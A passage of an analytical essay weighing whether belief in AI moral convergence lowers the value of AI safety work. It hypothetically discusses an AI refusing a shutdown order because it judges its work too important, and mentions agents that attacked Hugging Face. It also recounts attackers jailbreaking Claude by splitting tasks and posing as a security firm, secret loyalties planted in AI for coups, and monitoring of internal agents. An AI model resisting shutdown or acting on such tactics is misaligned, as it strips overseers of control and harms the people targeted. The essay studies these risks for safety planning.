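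Real risk probably combines the two kinds. If the steps contribute a total of 0.16 to *hT* and each year adds 0.01, shortening the interval from four years to one reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 18% to 16%. Testing a new system takes time, and the harm from rushing it could easily outweigh this small benefit. If rushed testing raised the risk of each of the ten generations from 2% to 4%, the total risk would be about 33%.

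Reaching superintelligence sooner may not reduce even the danger that Yudkowsky feared in 1997. MacAskill expects advanced AI to bring many new technologies within years or decades, and he mentions widely accessible bioweapons as one possible result. If AI brought forward nanoweapons as much as it brought forward superintelligence, people who raced to superintelligence would still face nanoweapons before they reached it.

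Whether slowing down is safer also depends on how well people use the extra time. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 0.05 but falls by a fifth each year as people find and fix problems. The total chance of catastrophe would then never exceed about 20%, however long the interval lasted. If they learned nothing and the yearly risk stayed at 0.05, the total would reach 78% over thirty years.

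The case for racing also assumes that convergence is true. If it is false, there is no moral threshold to reach, and racing only brings forward a superintelligence that may have terrible goals and will not outgrow them. People who are unsure about convergence therefore have less reason to race than the table suggests, even if all the risk accumulates with time.

### How fast AI is developing

AI is already speeding up its own development, so the table's fourfold increase in speed may be less extreme than it seems. An early sign was AI's performance on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later.

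Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives direct evidence of how much AI contributes to the company's own research. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

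Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate copies of Claude then judged the level of automation, so the company was using its own product to assess that product.

A large share of AI-led work also doesn't imply an equally large gain in speed. If the 26% had once taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, since supervision takes time.

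METR tried to measure the speed of AI development at Anthropic, which gave it test scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. A four-year interval would shrink to about three years at the low end and sixteen months at the high end.

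METR attributed most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI's contribution to research. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check this finding. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that sharing the details would risk showing others how to go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training new models.

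Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That was almost two years before the date for which Anthropic's figures show Claude leading less than 1% of research. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. A burst of progress from new methods can fade, but the acceleration could sustain itself if AI improves the research that produces better AI.

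When AI helps to build its successors, it may be able to influence their goals. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people examined about 50 of them. There is no evidence that any of these agents tried to pass its goals on to a later model, but if one did, other AI systems would be the first to check its actions.

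Anthropic also reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. IT之家 notes that safety research often needs less computing power than training leading models, so this figure understates the effort that goes into safety research.

None of these measurements shows how quickly AI is approaching the moral threshold. They mostly concern programming and research, and the results of *MoReBench* suggest that moral reasoning does not automatically improve along with those skills. This matters because racing is meant to shorten the interval in which AI is dangerous but not yet morally reliable. Suppose that, at the present pace, AI would reach the danger threshold in two years and the moral threshold in six, an interval of four years. If progress towards both doubled in speed, AI would reach them in one year and three, and the interval would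 shrink to two years. But if only progress towards the danger threshold doubled in speed, AI would reach it in one year and still need six to reach the moral threshold, so racing would lengthen the interval to five years.

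## Human misuse of AI that does as it is told

An AI with no harmful goals of its own could still cause a catastrophe because somebody told it to. Most alignment research aims to make AI intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its operator intends. There is good reason for this, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face plainly weren't intent-aligned. But if an operator intends harm, an intent-aligned AI will try to cause it.

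### Why misuse depends so little on metaethics

Misuse requires only that some people want to do serious harm, that AI can help them, and that it obeys. The first is clear from history, and the other two are questions about engineering. Moral realists and anti-realists can agree on all three. Someone who fears that AI will have bad goals, by contrast, must explain why greater intelligence wouldn't correct them, and that explanation depends on the disputes about orthogonality and internalism.

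Even if an AI has begun to discover moral truths, this does little to protect people while it still obeys orders to harm them. Similarly, a clerk may privately think that a deportation list is wicked and type it anyway, and his opinion doesn't help the people on the list.

One essayist contrasts a child's foam sword with the atomic bomb. A girl hits a boy with the sword because he blew out the candles on his birthday cake, and Harry Truman bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing roughly 200,000 people. Both weapons worked as their users intended. The girl's poor grasp of ethics hardly matters because foam can't do much damage, whereas a moral mistake by Truman would have been catastrophic. The example also shows that the user need not be a villain. Truman wanted, among other things, to protect American troops, and people still disagree about whether he was right.

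The essayist concludes that nobody should build powerful AI until people have worked out what its goals ought to be. The contrast doesn't support such a strong conclusion. People have never agreed about ethics, but laws, elections and divided powers have limited the damage from their mistakes, though the essayist fears that powerful AI would make these checks useless. Unlike a bomb, an AI can also help its user think. A thoughtful user might reach better moral views with an obedient AI than without one, but a user who never asked for moral advice would get none.

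### Espionage and surveillance

In September 2025 Anthropic detected attacks on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes them with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and broke into a few of its targets. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude did 80–90% of the work, including sorting the stolen data by its value to spies.

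Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests, so the attackers deceived it by giving it small tasks that looked innocent and telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm. More moral knowledge would not have helped Claude detect the lie, because its mistake was about the facts, like that of an honest locksmith who opens a door for a burglar claiming to live there.

All these figures come from Anthropic's own account, which does not name the victims. A day after publication, the company corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. The 80–90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much it added to what the attackers could have done without it, since a state could presumably have hired more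 hackers. The campaign is good evidence that people can turn a capable AI to bad ends in spite of its training, but much weaker evidence about how much extra harm they can do with it.

Governments also use AI against their critics. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on eight months of misuse. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, three accounts aligned with a Chinese municipal security service had used Claude for surveillance and repression abroad, and a user linked to Iran had designed software for mass surveillance at home. These users needed an AI that could program competently and would follow instructions, but it didn't need to have sinister goals.

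### Biological weapons

Most of the damage from hacking can be repaired, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether AI makes one more likely. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to the models.

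The central measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and usually got further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

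This is only moderately reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. So few people completed the core sequence that, even if AI had doubled the odds of doing so, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Newer models may also be more useful. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice. The beginners were therefore held back partly by faults in the models, which developers are steadily removing, and not only by their own lack of practical skill. Another laboratory trial would be needed to show whether better advice would get more beginners to the end of the sequence.

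Anthropic's assessments also look at more skilled users. Its CB-1 threshold concerns the ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 the ability to help make novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It explains that Opus 5.5 shares several weaknesses with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and that these limit the ability of Opus 5.5 to replace scarce human experts.

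This judgement has its own weaknesses, since Anthropic was assessing a product it wanted to sell and had recently reworded the test. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the new wording looks harder to meet. Models below the threshold can still be dangerous. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was also below it, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

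Actual cases are hard to interpret. Anthropic's misuse report describes five in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, but the company could not establish that any of them intended harm. The same research might lead to a vaccine. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, points out in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that information is only one small step towards an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent.

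### Seizing power

An obedient AI could also help someone take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the need for other people's cooperation has always limited would-be dictators, and that advanced AI could remove this limit. They describe three ways in which it could happen:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
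- Someone involved in building an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while an army or government came to rely on it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at, for example, planning, hacking or designing weapons.

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. Suppose a coup needs *n* people to follow orders, and each independently has a chance *r* of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is about 0.6% if *r* is 5% and *n* is 100. If a hundred copies of one AI with the same 5% chance of refusing do the work instead, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance that none refuses could be close to 95%. Real soldiers are not independent,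 since they watch each other, and a coup can survive some refusals, but replacing many people who could each refuse with copies of one AI still removes a safeguard.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument relies on history and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The surveillance cases are a small piece of evidence, because Anthropic found some users had AI doing the work of an engineering team. Engineers sometimes resign or talk to journalists. A ruler who no longer needed them would find it easier to take power, and perhaps to lock in his values afterwards.

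### Whether a morally reliable AI would refuse

The best reply from defenders of convergence is that misuse would end once AI passed the moral threshold. Such an AI would refuse to help a poisoner or a usurper. The similarity of its copies would then be an advantage, because if one refused to serve a junta, they all would. The junta could not prevent this by training the AI to obey, since moral convergence is supposed to happen whatever goals a mind starts with.

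If convergence is true, this holds for any AI beyond the threshold that knows what it is taking part in. The espionage campaign shows why that knowledge matters. A superintelligence would be much harder to fool than Claude was, but people could still divide a project among many copies and show each one only a harmless part.

The larger difficulty is that people may keep using AI that has not reached the threshold. One incentive to do so is that customers dislike refusals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because the filters had been stopping too much legitimate work. It kept its restrictions on riskier subjects such as virology. The decision was probably sensible, but a developer bears most of the commercial cost of each refusal while everyone shares the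 benefit, so developers will tend to make their models refuse less than would be best for the public.

Greater capability doesn't seem to offset this pressure so far. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in practice, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work, which suggests that the low refusal rate came from a general willingness to help. In the earlier formula, *M* = max(*K*, *R*), training that makes a model more compliant may raise *R*, the capability at which it would reliably act on its moral beliefs. If *R* is already higher than *K*, this raises the moral threshold and lengthens the interval.

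A state might have even stronger reasons to prefer AI that obeys. Suppose each new model is better at monitoring dissidents, until one refuses to monitor them. The security service could keep using the last model that obeyed, so the dissidents would be no safer even though moral convergence was true.

Weaker systems will remain available in any case, as open-weight models already are. Guerra's team found that several of these were roughly comparable to the leading models, and could remove their safeguards easily and cheaply. Some users look for alternatives when a model refuses to help. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a researcher who turned to less restricted models after Claude refused to help with a proposal to make a virus more transmissible.

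Developers sometimes deliberately send users to older models. Anthropic restricted some suspicious accounts to older, less capable versions of Claude, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the company reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. This makes sense while the older model is too weak to do great harm. Once the older model is capable enough to do it, sending people there would defeat the purpose of the newer model's refusal.

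### The danger of an AI that overrules its users

Rushing to prevent misuse by building AI that puts morality above its instructions is dangerous if the AI's moral judgement is mistaken. Even a fairly accurate AI could be mistaken most of the times it overruled people. Suppose one order in 10,000 is gravely wrong, and an AI recognises 99% of the gravely wrong orders but also condemns 1% of the innocent ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would condemn about 101, of which about 100 would be innocent.

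The harm from an AI wrongly suspecting its users depends on what it does next. If it only refuses to help, a hundred people have to explain themselves or find help elsewhere, and some useful research suffers. If it locks them out of their laboratories, or takes control of a government to stop what it believes is a massacre, its mistakes could themselves be catastrophes. It therefore seems wiser to build AI that refuses to take part in serious wrongdoing but does not act against its users to prevent it. This would stop much misuse without letting the AI impose its moral views on everyone else.

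But the distinction between refusing and overruling is not always clear. An AI that ran a country's power stations could do enormous harm by stopping work. An AI could also refuse an order to switch itself off because it believed its work was too important, and if it was wrong, people would be unable to correct it. Developers could require it to obey that order whatever it believed. They would then have to make sure that only the right people could give the order, since anyone planning a coup would want to switch off an AI that refused to help.

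## How much safety work is worth if moral realism is true

Someone who believes in convergence could accept that AI might do irreversible harm before it became morally reliable, and still doubt that safety work would do much good if moral realism is true. They might think the harm is very unlikely, or that people would be unable to prevent it. A rough calculation shows how strong these doubts would have to be for the wager to still hold.

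### Measuring leverage

Let *p* now stand for the chance of an irreversible catastrophe if nobody does a given piece of work, and *k* for the share of that chance that the work removes. Let *V* be the value of the future if humanity avoids the catastrophe, on a scale from 0 (the future after a catastrophe) to 1 (about the best future anyone could hope for). The leverage of the work is then

*p* × *k* × *V*.

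If a dam has a 20% chance of bursting and a repair would cut that chance by a quarter, the repair makes the town downstream 5 percentage points more likely to survive. The repair does less good if everyone was going to leave the town the following year anyway.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses much the same measure to compare worlds in which AI develops quickly or slowly. It multiplies the reduction in the risk of AI takeover by the value of the future without a takeover. It is a self-described rough note, but it shows how much *V* can matter. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% better if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because the faster world has a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world might therefore do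 as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

People who accept the wager put *p* near zero in realist worlds because they expect advanced AI to be good by default there. The timing objection is that *p* must also include the harm AI could do before it became good.

### A worked example

Suppose a donor has 40% credence in a realist world, and a project would remove a tenth of the risk in any world (*k* = 0.10). In a realist world, *p* is 0.18, the risk over four years at 5% a year. In other worlds, including those where moral realism is true but AI never comes to act on moral truths, *p* is 0.30 because no convergence would ever end the danger. These numbers are illustrative.

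| | Realist world | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Leverage if *V* is 1 in both | 0.0180 | 0.0300 |
| Credence × leverage | 0.0072 | 0.0180 |
| Leverage if *V* is 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.0162 | 0.0150 |
| Credence × leverage | 0.0065 | 0.0090 |

If *V* is 1 everywhere, realist worlds account for about 29% of the expected benefit. If convergence makes a surviving future better, so that *V* is 0.9 in realist worlds and 0.5 elsewhere, they account for about 42%. In that case, the project has slightly more leverage in a realist world than elsewhere. Realist worlds still account for less than half of the benefit, but only because the donor thinks they are less likely.

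On the wager's premises, someone who is 90% confident in convergence should value safety work at 10% of what it would be worth if convergence were certainly false. With the risks above and *V* at 1 everywhere, she should value it at 64%.

### How good a surviving future would be

There is some reason to think *V* is higher in realist worlds. Forethought's essay on convergence argues that people are more likely to agree on the right moral view, and be moved by it, if realism is true, though this is far from guaranteed. If realism is false, even two people who want as much happiness as possible may disagree about which experiences are best. They could work together for a long time on curing diseases and ending poverty, but once technology let them fill galaxies with the experiences they preferred, each might think the other was wasting nearly everything.

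In the same essay, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of what it could be. The donor's estimate is much higher, since a 40% credence in worlds with a *V* of 0.9 alone contributes about 36%. So MacAskill must think that a convergence leading to a near-best future is unlikely. If the donor adopted a similar view, with 5% credence in a realist world where *V* is 0.9 and a *V* of only 0.05 elsewhere, the average for a surviving future would be about 0.10. With *p* and *k* unchanged, realist worlds would still account for about 36% of the expected benefit, because so much of the value would be in the few good futures.

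The scale also favours the timing objection by assigning zero value to every future after a catastrophe, even one in which the AI that killed humanity later converged. If that AI's civilisation had a value of 0.8 and a surviving humanity would have reached 0.9, preventing the catastrophe would add only 0.1. Realist worlds would then account for about 7% of the benefit, assuming a catastrophe in non-realist worlds still left nothing of value.

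The 7% figure applies only to someone who cares about the distant future and not about people alive today. It also doesn't apply if the catastrophe is a lock-in of bad values.

### What would restore the wager

The wager would be right for practical purposes if *p* were tiny in realist worlds. With *V* at 1 everywhere, the donor's *p* would have to fall from 18% to about 0.45% for realist worlds to account for only 1% of the benefit. At a yearly risk of 5%, that would require an interval of about a month.

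To keep *p* within the limit, the donor would have to be about 97.5% sure that AI will become morally reliable before it becomes dangerous, assuming she puts the risk at 18% if it doesn't. If she were only 90% sure, her overall *p* would be 1.8%, four times the limit. Being 97.5% sure is hard to justify, because current models can give good moral advice and still sabotage code or break into companies.

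The wager would also hold for any work that had no effect during the interval, since *k* would be zero in realist worlds. Research that applies only to systems far beyond the moral threshold could be one example. Nearly all safety work could be another, if AI passed through the interval too quickly for that work to help.

This second possibility is harder to rule out. Better instructions and safeguards greatly reduced the bad behaviour of OpenAI's models in its own tests, so people can reduce some harm from capable AI. But nobody has measured how much any project reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and 10% is a guess. The *extra* reduction from one more project also matters. Forethought notes that when a problem is less severe, or governments and other institutions are already working on it, fewer great opportunities are left for anyone else. This might be true of a realist world if its dangers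 were obvious and short-lived.

Even if the wager fails, someone sympathetic to it can still argue that lower leverage justifies moving some effort away from realist worlds. With *V* at 1 everywhere, the donor's project has only 60% as much leverage in a realist world as in other worlds. A project that worked only in non-realist worlds would be worth two and a half times as much to her as an equally effective one that worked only in realist worlds.

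This is a good reason to put more effort into the other worlds, but not all of it, because the first researcher on a neglected problem usually does more good than the hundredth. In the simplest model of such diminishing returns, *k* rises with the logarithm of the money spent, so each doubling of the money adds the same amount to *k*. The donor should then give about 29% of her money to projects for realist worlds and 71% to projects for the others. Most projects help in both kinds of world, so she would rarely have to split her money so cleanly.

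### Which kinds of safety work gain or lose

On the wager's premises, a person's confidence in convergence cannot change how she ranks safety projects, but it can if *p* is above zero in realist worlds. Suppose one project would prevent misuse and remove 6% of the risk in every world, while another would specify the final values of a superintelligence and remove 8% of the risk, but only where convergence is false. With *V* at 1, the donor with 40% credence in a realist world would choose the work on final values if she ignored realist worlds (0.0144 against 0.0108). If she counts them, she should prefer to prevent misuse (0.0151 against 0.0144). The ranking changes when her credence passes about 36%.

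Preventing misuse keeps most of its value if moral realism is true. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would make it harder to start a pandemic with the help of any model in use before moral convergence, or of older models that people kept afterwards. Defences that would take thirty years to build are worth less if realism is true, because a morally reliable superintelligence might arrive first and build better ones.

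**Securing and monitoring current systems** may even be worth more in realist worlds than elsewhere. Forethought thinks the most viable ways of preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted models to restrain stronger ones, for instance by watching their behaviour or protecting critical systems from attack. Such methods may not work for long against a superintelligence. If convergence is false, people will eventually need something better, but in a realist world the controls only have to last until AI becomes morally reliable. If temporary controls removed 30% of the risk in a realist world and 10% elsewhere, their leverage would be 0.054 and 0.030 respectively, with *V* at 1.

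These controls help only if people have enough time to use them. Forethought warns that weaker models will be less able to restrain stronger ones if capabilities rise rapidly, so someone who believes in convergence has reason to want the controls ready before the interval begins.

**Slowing deployment** is harder to judge, because in a realist world it could also lengthen the interval before moral convergence. Forethought suggests that the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high yearly risk of engineered pandemics and great-power war, which is a reason to spend fewer years in that period. The case against delay is weaker if convergence is false.

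The effect of a slowdown depends on whether it delays release or research. If a company withholds a dangerous model from the public but continues its research, it reduces misuse but may not lengthen the interval. It also may not reduce the danger from what the model itself does, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside a company's tests. Stopping all research during the interval would lengthen it.

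**Specifying final values for a superintelligence** loses the most value if moral realism is true. Forethought distinguishes reducing the risk of takeover from improving the future if no takeover happens. The value of improving that future depends on how much better people can make it, and in this case they could add very little by writing down values that a superintelligence would find for itself.

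There are two exceptions. Developers still have to give some values to the AI systems they build before convergence, and good values would make those systems less dangerous. Work on values could also affect whether convergence ever happens, since an AI built to defend a fixed list of values might prevent it. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary approach" to alignment, in which several moral views share influence over what an AI does. That seems better suited to people who are unsure whether their own view is correct, though the AI would still need a way to change which views are included.

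Forethought also counts preventing AI-enabled coups as a way of improving the future rather than reducing takeover risk. This work is still valuable if moral realism is true, because a dictator could lock in his own values before AI converged. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of an early draft thought even a global dictator might well bring about a nearly ideal future by working out what was good and coming to want it, though this requires him to be willing to listen.

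### The opposing wager

Some people make the opposite bet. They think that nothing matters if moral realism is false, so only worlds in which it is true should affect their decisions. Tomasik sets out the reasoning as a formula. If *P* is the probability of moral realism, the expected value of an action is

*P* × (its value if realism is true) + (1 − *P*) × 0.

The second term is zero, as in Yudkowsky's 1997 argument, so *P* cannot change which action is best. More recently, a moral realist ended an essay on AI safety by saying that safety may be far easier if realism is true, "and if it isn't, well then nothing matters."

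Anyone who accepted both wagers would have to consider safety work worthless, because the original wager gives it no value in realist worlds and the opposing wager gives it none elsewhere. The timing objection changes this because safety work can still prevent harm in realist worlds before AI converges. In the worked example, the opposing wager removes the 0.0180 of expected benefit from other worlds, but the 0.0072 from realist worlds remains, all of it from preventing such early harm. Someone who accepts the opposing wager should then care a great deal about misuse and monitoring, and hardly at all about final values.

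Moral realism can be true even if AI systems don't converge on the moral facts. So someone who thinks nothing matters unless there are moral facts should still want to stop an AI from ignoring them, and specifying its final values might help. She can neglect that work only if she expects realism to lead to convergence. Carlsmith thinks the most credible kinds of non-naturalist realism, on which moral facts are not part of the natural world, do predict more agreement among aliens and AI systems that have had enough opportunity to reflect, just as we would expect them to agree about mathematics. But AI systems that agree about what is right may still not act on it.

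The opposing wager is also a poor reason to *believe* in realism. One blogger gives moral realism 85% and the opposing wager 50%, adds half of the remaining 15%, and arrives at "a 92.5% chance that moral realism is true". At most, this calculation shows how often he should act as if realism were true. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain would ruin his suit has no more evidence that it will rain. For the same reason, the wager shouldn't make anyone less confident in evolution. Carlsmith mentions a friend drawn to the wager who wondered whether it should, because evolution makes it harder to explain how people could know objective moral facts.

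### The anti-realist reply

Anti-realists mostly reject the claim that nothing matters if anti-realism is true. Tomasik says what happens would still matter to us, much as atheists can care about behaving well without thinking God commands it. If someone published the moral truth in a book, Tomasik would read it out of interest but wouldn't feel obliged to obey it.

People who defend the opposing wager often appeal to modesty. Many intelligent philosophers are realists, they argue, so even a confident anti-realist should allow that realism may be right. Tomasik points out that modesty also counts against the wager, because many intelligent anti-realists think things matter without moral facts. If the donor gives these anti-realists a 50% chance of being right about this and keeps the rest of the example, with *V* at 1, realist worlds would supply about 44% of the benefit. With a 10% chance,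 realist worlds would supply 80%, and she would still have some reason to care about anti-realist worlds.

Carlsmith tests the wager with an imaginary angel called Martha, who knows the truth about metaethics (the study of what morality is). She offers you a hundred dollars if non-naturalist realism is true, but if it is false, she will burn you, your family and a hundred children alive. For someone who has 1% credence in realism and thinks nothing matters if it is false, the deal is worth one dollar in expectation, so they ought to take it. Carlsmith thinks that because almost nobody would, people should be less sure that they are indifferent to what happens if realism is false.

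A defender of the wager can reply that fear of burning is only a psychological fact. If nihilism is true, and there are no facts about what anyone should do, then nobody *should* refuse the deal. Carlsmith agrees, but says that nobody should accept it either. Nihilism is different from the view that people should be indifferent. A nihilist can want to save a child from a fire, and do it. Deciding only by what people *should* do gives no weight to what she cares about.

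AI developers could actually face a choice somewhat like Martha's. Tomasik worries about people who would program a superintelligence to care about moral truth and trust that the future would then go well. If there is no moral truth, nobody knows what the machine would do. A developer who took the opposing wager seriously might build it anyway, because under that wager what happens in a world without moral truth doesn't count.

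Another critic argues that it begs the question to wager on "irreducible normativity", the idea that there are facts about what people ought to do that nobody can restate in other terms. To say that actions matter infinitely more if such facts exist, a person must already have decided that her other concerns count for nothing in comparison, which the anti-realist denies. There is no neutral position from which to settle the dispute, because it is about which goals to have.

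He concedes that the wager works for a few people, those whose deepest goal is only to do what is right in this irreducible sense. He has met two people who said they would bet their life's impact on it, and he calls this "metaethical fanaticism". To show where it could lead, he imagines a man, Bob, who has a loyal and safe superintelligent AI. The AI tells Bob that the kind of moral truth he wants almost certainly does not exist, but that there is a 0.2% chance the idea makes sense after all. Bob is delighted that the chance is so high and asks the AI to pursue it. The AI warns him that further inquiry would use up most of the universe's resources.

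Bob's story will not persuade someone who shares his goal, but most people who say they want to do the most good are thinking of things like health, kindness and freedom from pain. If they learned that "doing the most good" meant collecting pebbles, they would stop using the phrase.

### Whether value is comparable across metaethical views

The worked example measures the value of the future on the same scale whether or not moral realism is true, which may not be possible. MacAskill has pointed out that under anti-realism, actions have no objective value at all, rather than an objective value of zero. The donor's sum would then be 0.40 times a number plus 0.60 times something undefined, so the total would be undefined too. Even a tiny credence in anti-realism would make every such calculation undefined.

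Nobody can decide anything that way, so people need some other rule. One is to leave out any view that assigns no objective values, but this restores the opposing wager. Another is to count what people would care about if anti-realism were true. The donor then has to decide how much a life that matters objectively is worth relative to one that matters only to people, and Tomasik notes that different theories of value have no definite exchange rate.

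Carlsmith suggests an exchange rate for the simplest cases, where a person would hold the same moral views whether or not realism is true. She can say that the same things matter equally either way, so saving a life counts the same whatever the truth about metaethics. The example applies this rate by setting *V* at 1 everywhere. The rate is harder to apply when her moral views depend on her metaethics. She might think that creating extra happy people is very valuable if realism is true, but not care about it otherwise.

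Some people feel that value should count for more if it is objective. Carlsmith calls this extra weight "oomph" and uses an example to show how much it can affect a decision. Suppose a person gives 10% credence to non-naturalist realism, 1% to a view on which things matter in a purely natural world, and 89% to nihilism. She must choose between two buttons. The red one saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true, and the blue one saves *N* lives if it is false. If nihilist worlds count for nothing, she should press red unless *N* is more than 10. If she also thinks that everything matters ten times more when realism is true, she should press red unless *N* is more than 100. When *N* is 99, she would therefore give up a 90% chance of saving 99 people for a 10% chance of saving one.

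Extra weight for moral realism is also hard to limit. A god's commands might seem to matter even more than impersonal moral facts, and someone could always invent a theory on which things matter a trillion times more. Carlsmith has some sympathy for modest adjustments, but anyone who makes them needs a reason to stop before the most extravagant theory determines every decision.

One reader sympathetic to the wager objected that Carlsmith had misunderstood its appeal. This reader did not think that things matter *more* if realism is true, but could not see how to work out what matters if it is false. This more modest worry affects some decisions far more than others. An anti-realist may find it very hard to say how people should fill distant galaxies, but she will have much less trouble saying that she doesn't want an engineered virus to kill her neighbours.

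The difficulty also affects only *V*, the one part of the calculation that requires a comparison of value. The other parts are predictions about whether AI would converge, how dangerous it would be beforehand and how much a project would reduce the danger. Forethought suggests that readers who find moral realism confused can instead ask whether minds with very different starting points, such as humans, aliens and AI systems, would come to agree.

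The donor often doesn't need an exchange rate between realist worlds and others. If one project removes more of the risk than another in both, she should prefer it. She needs a rate only when the ranking differs between worlds, as it does for preventing misuse and specifying final values. At 40% credence in moral realism, preventing misuse is slightly better if lives count equally in both kinds of world. If she valued the future 10% less in realist worlds than in others, the two projects would be almost level, and at 20% less she should fund the work on final values.
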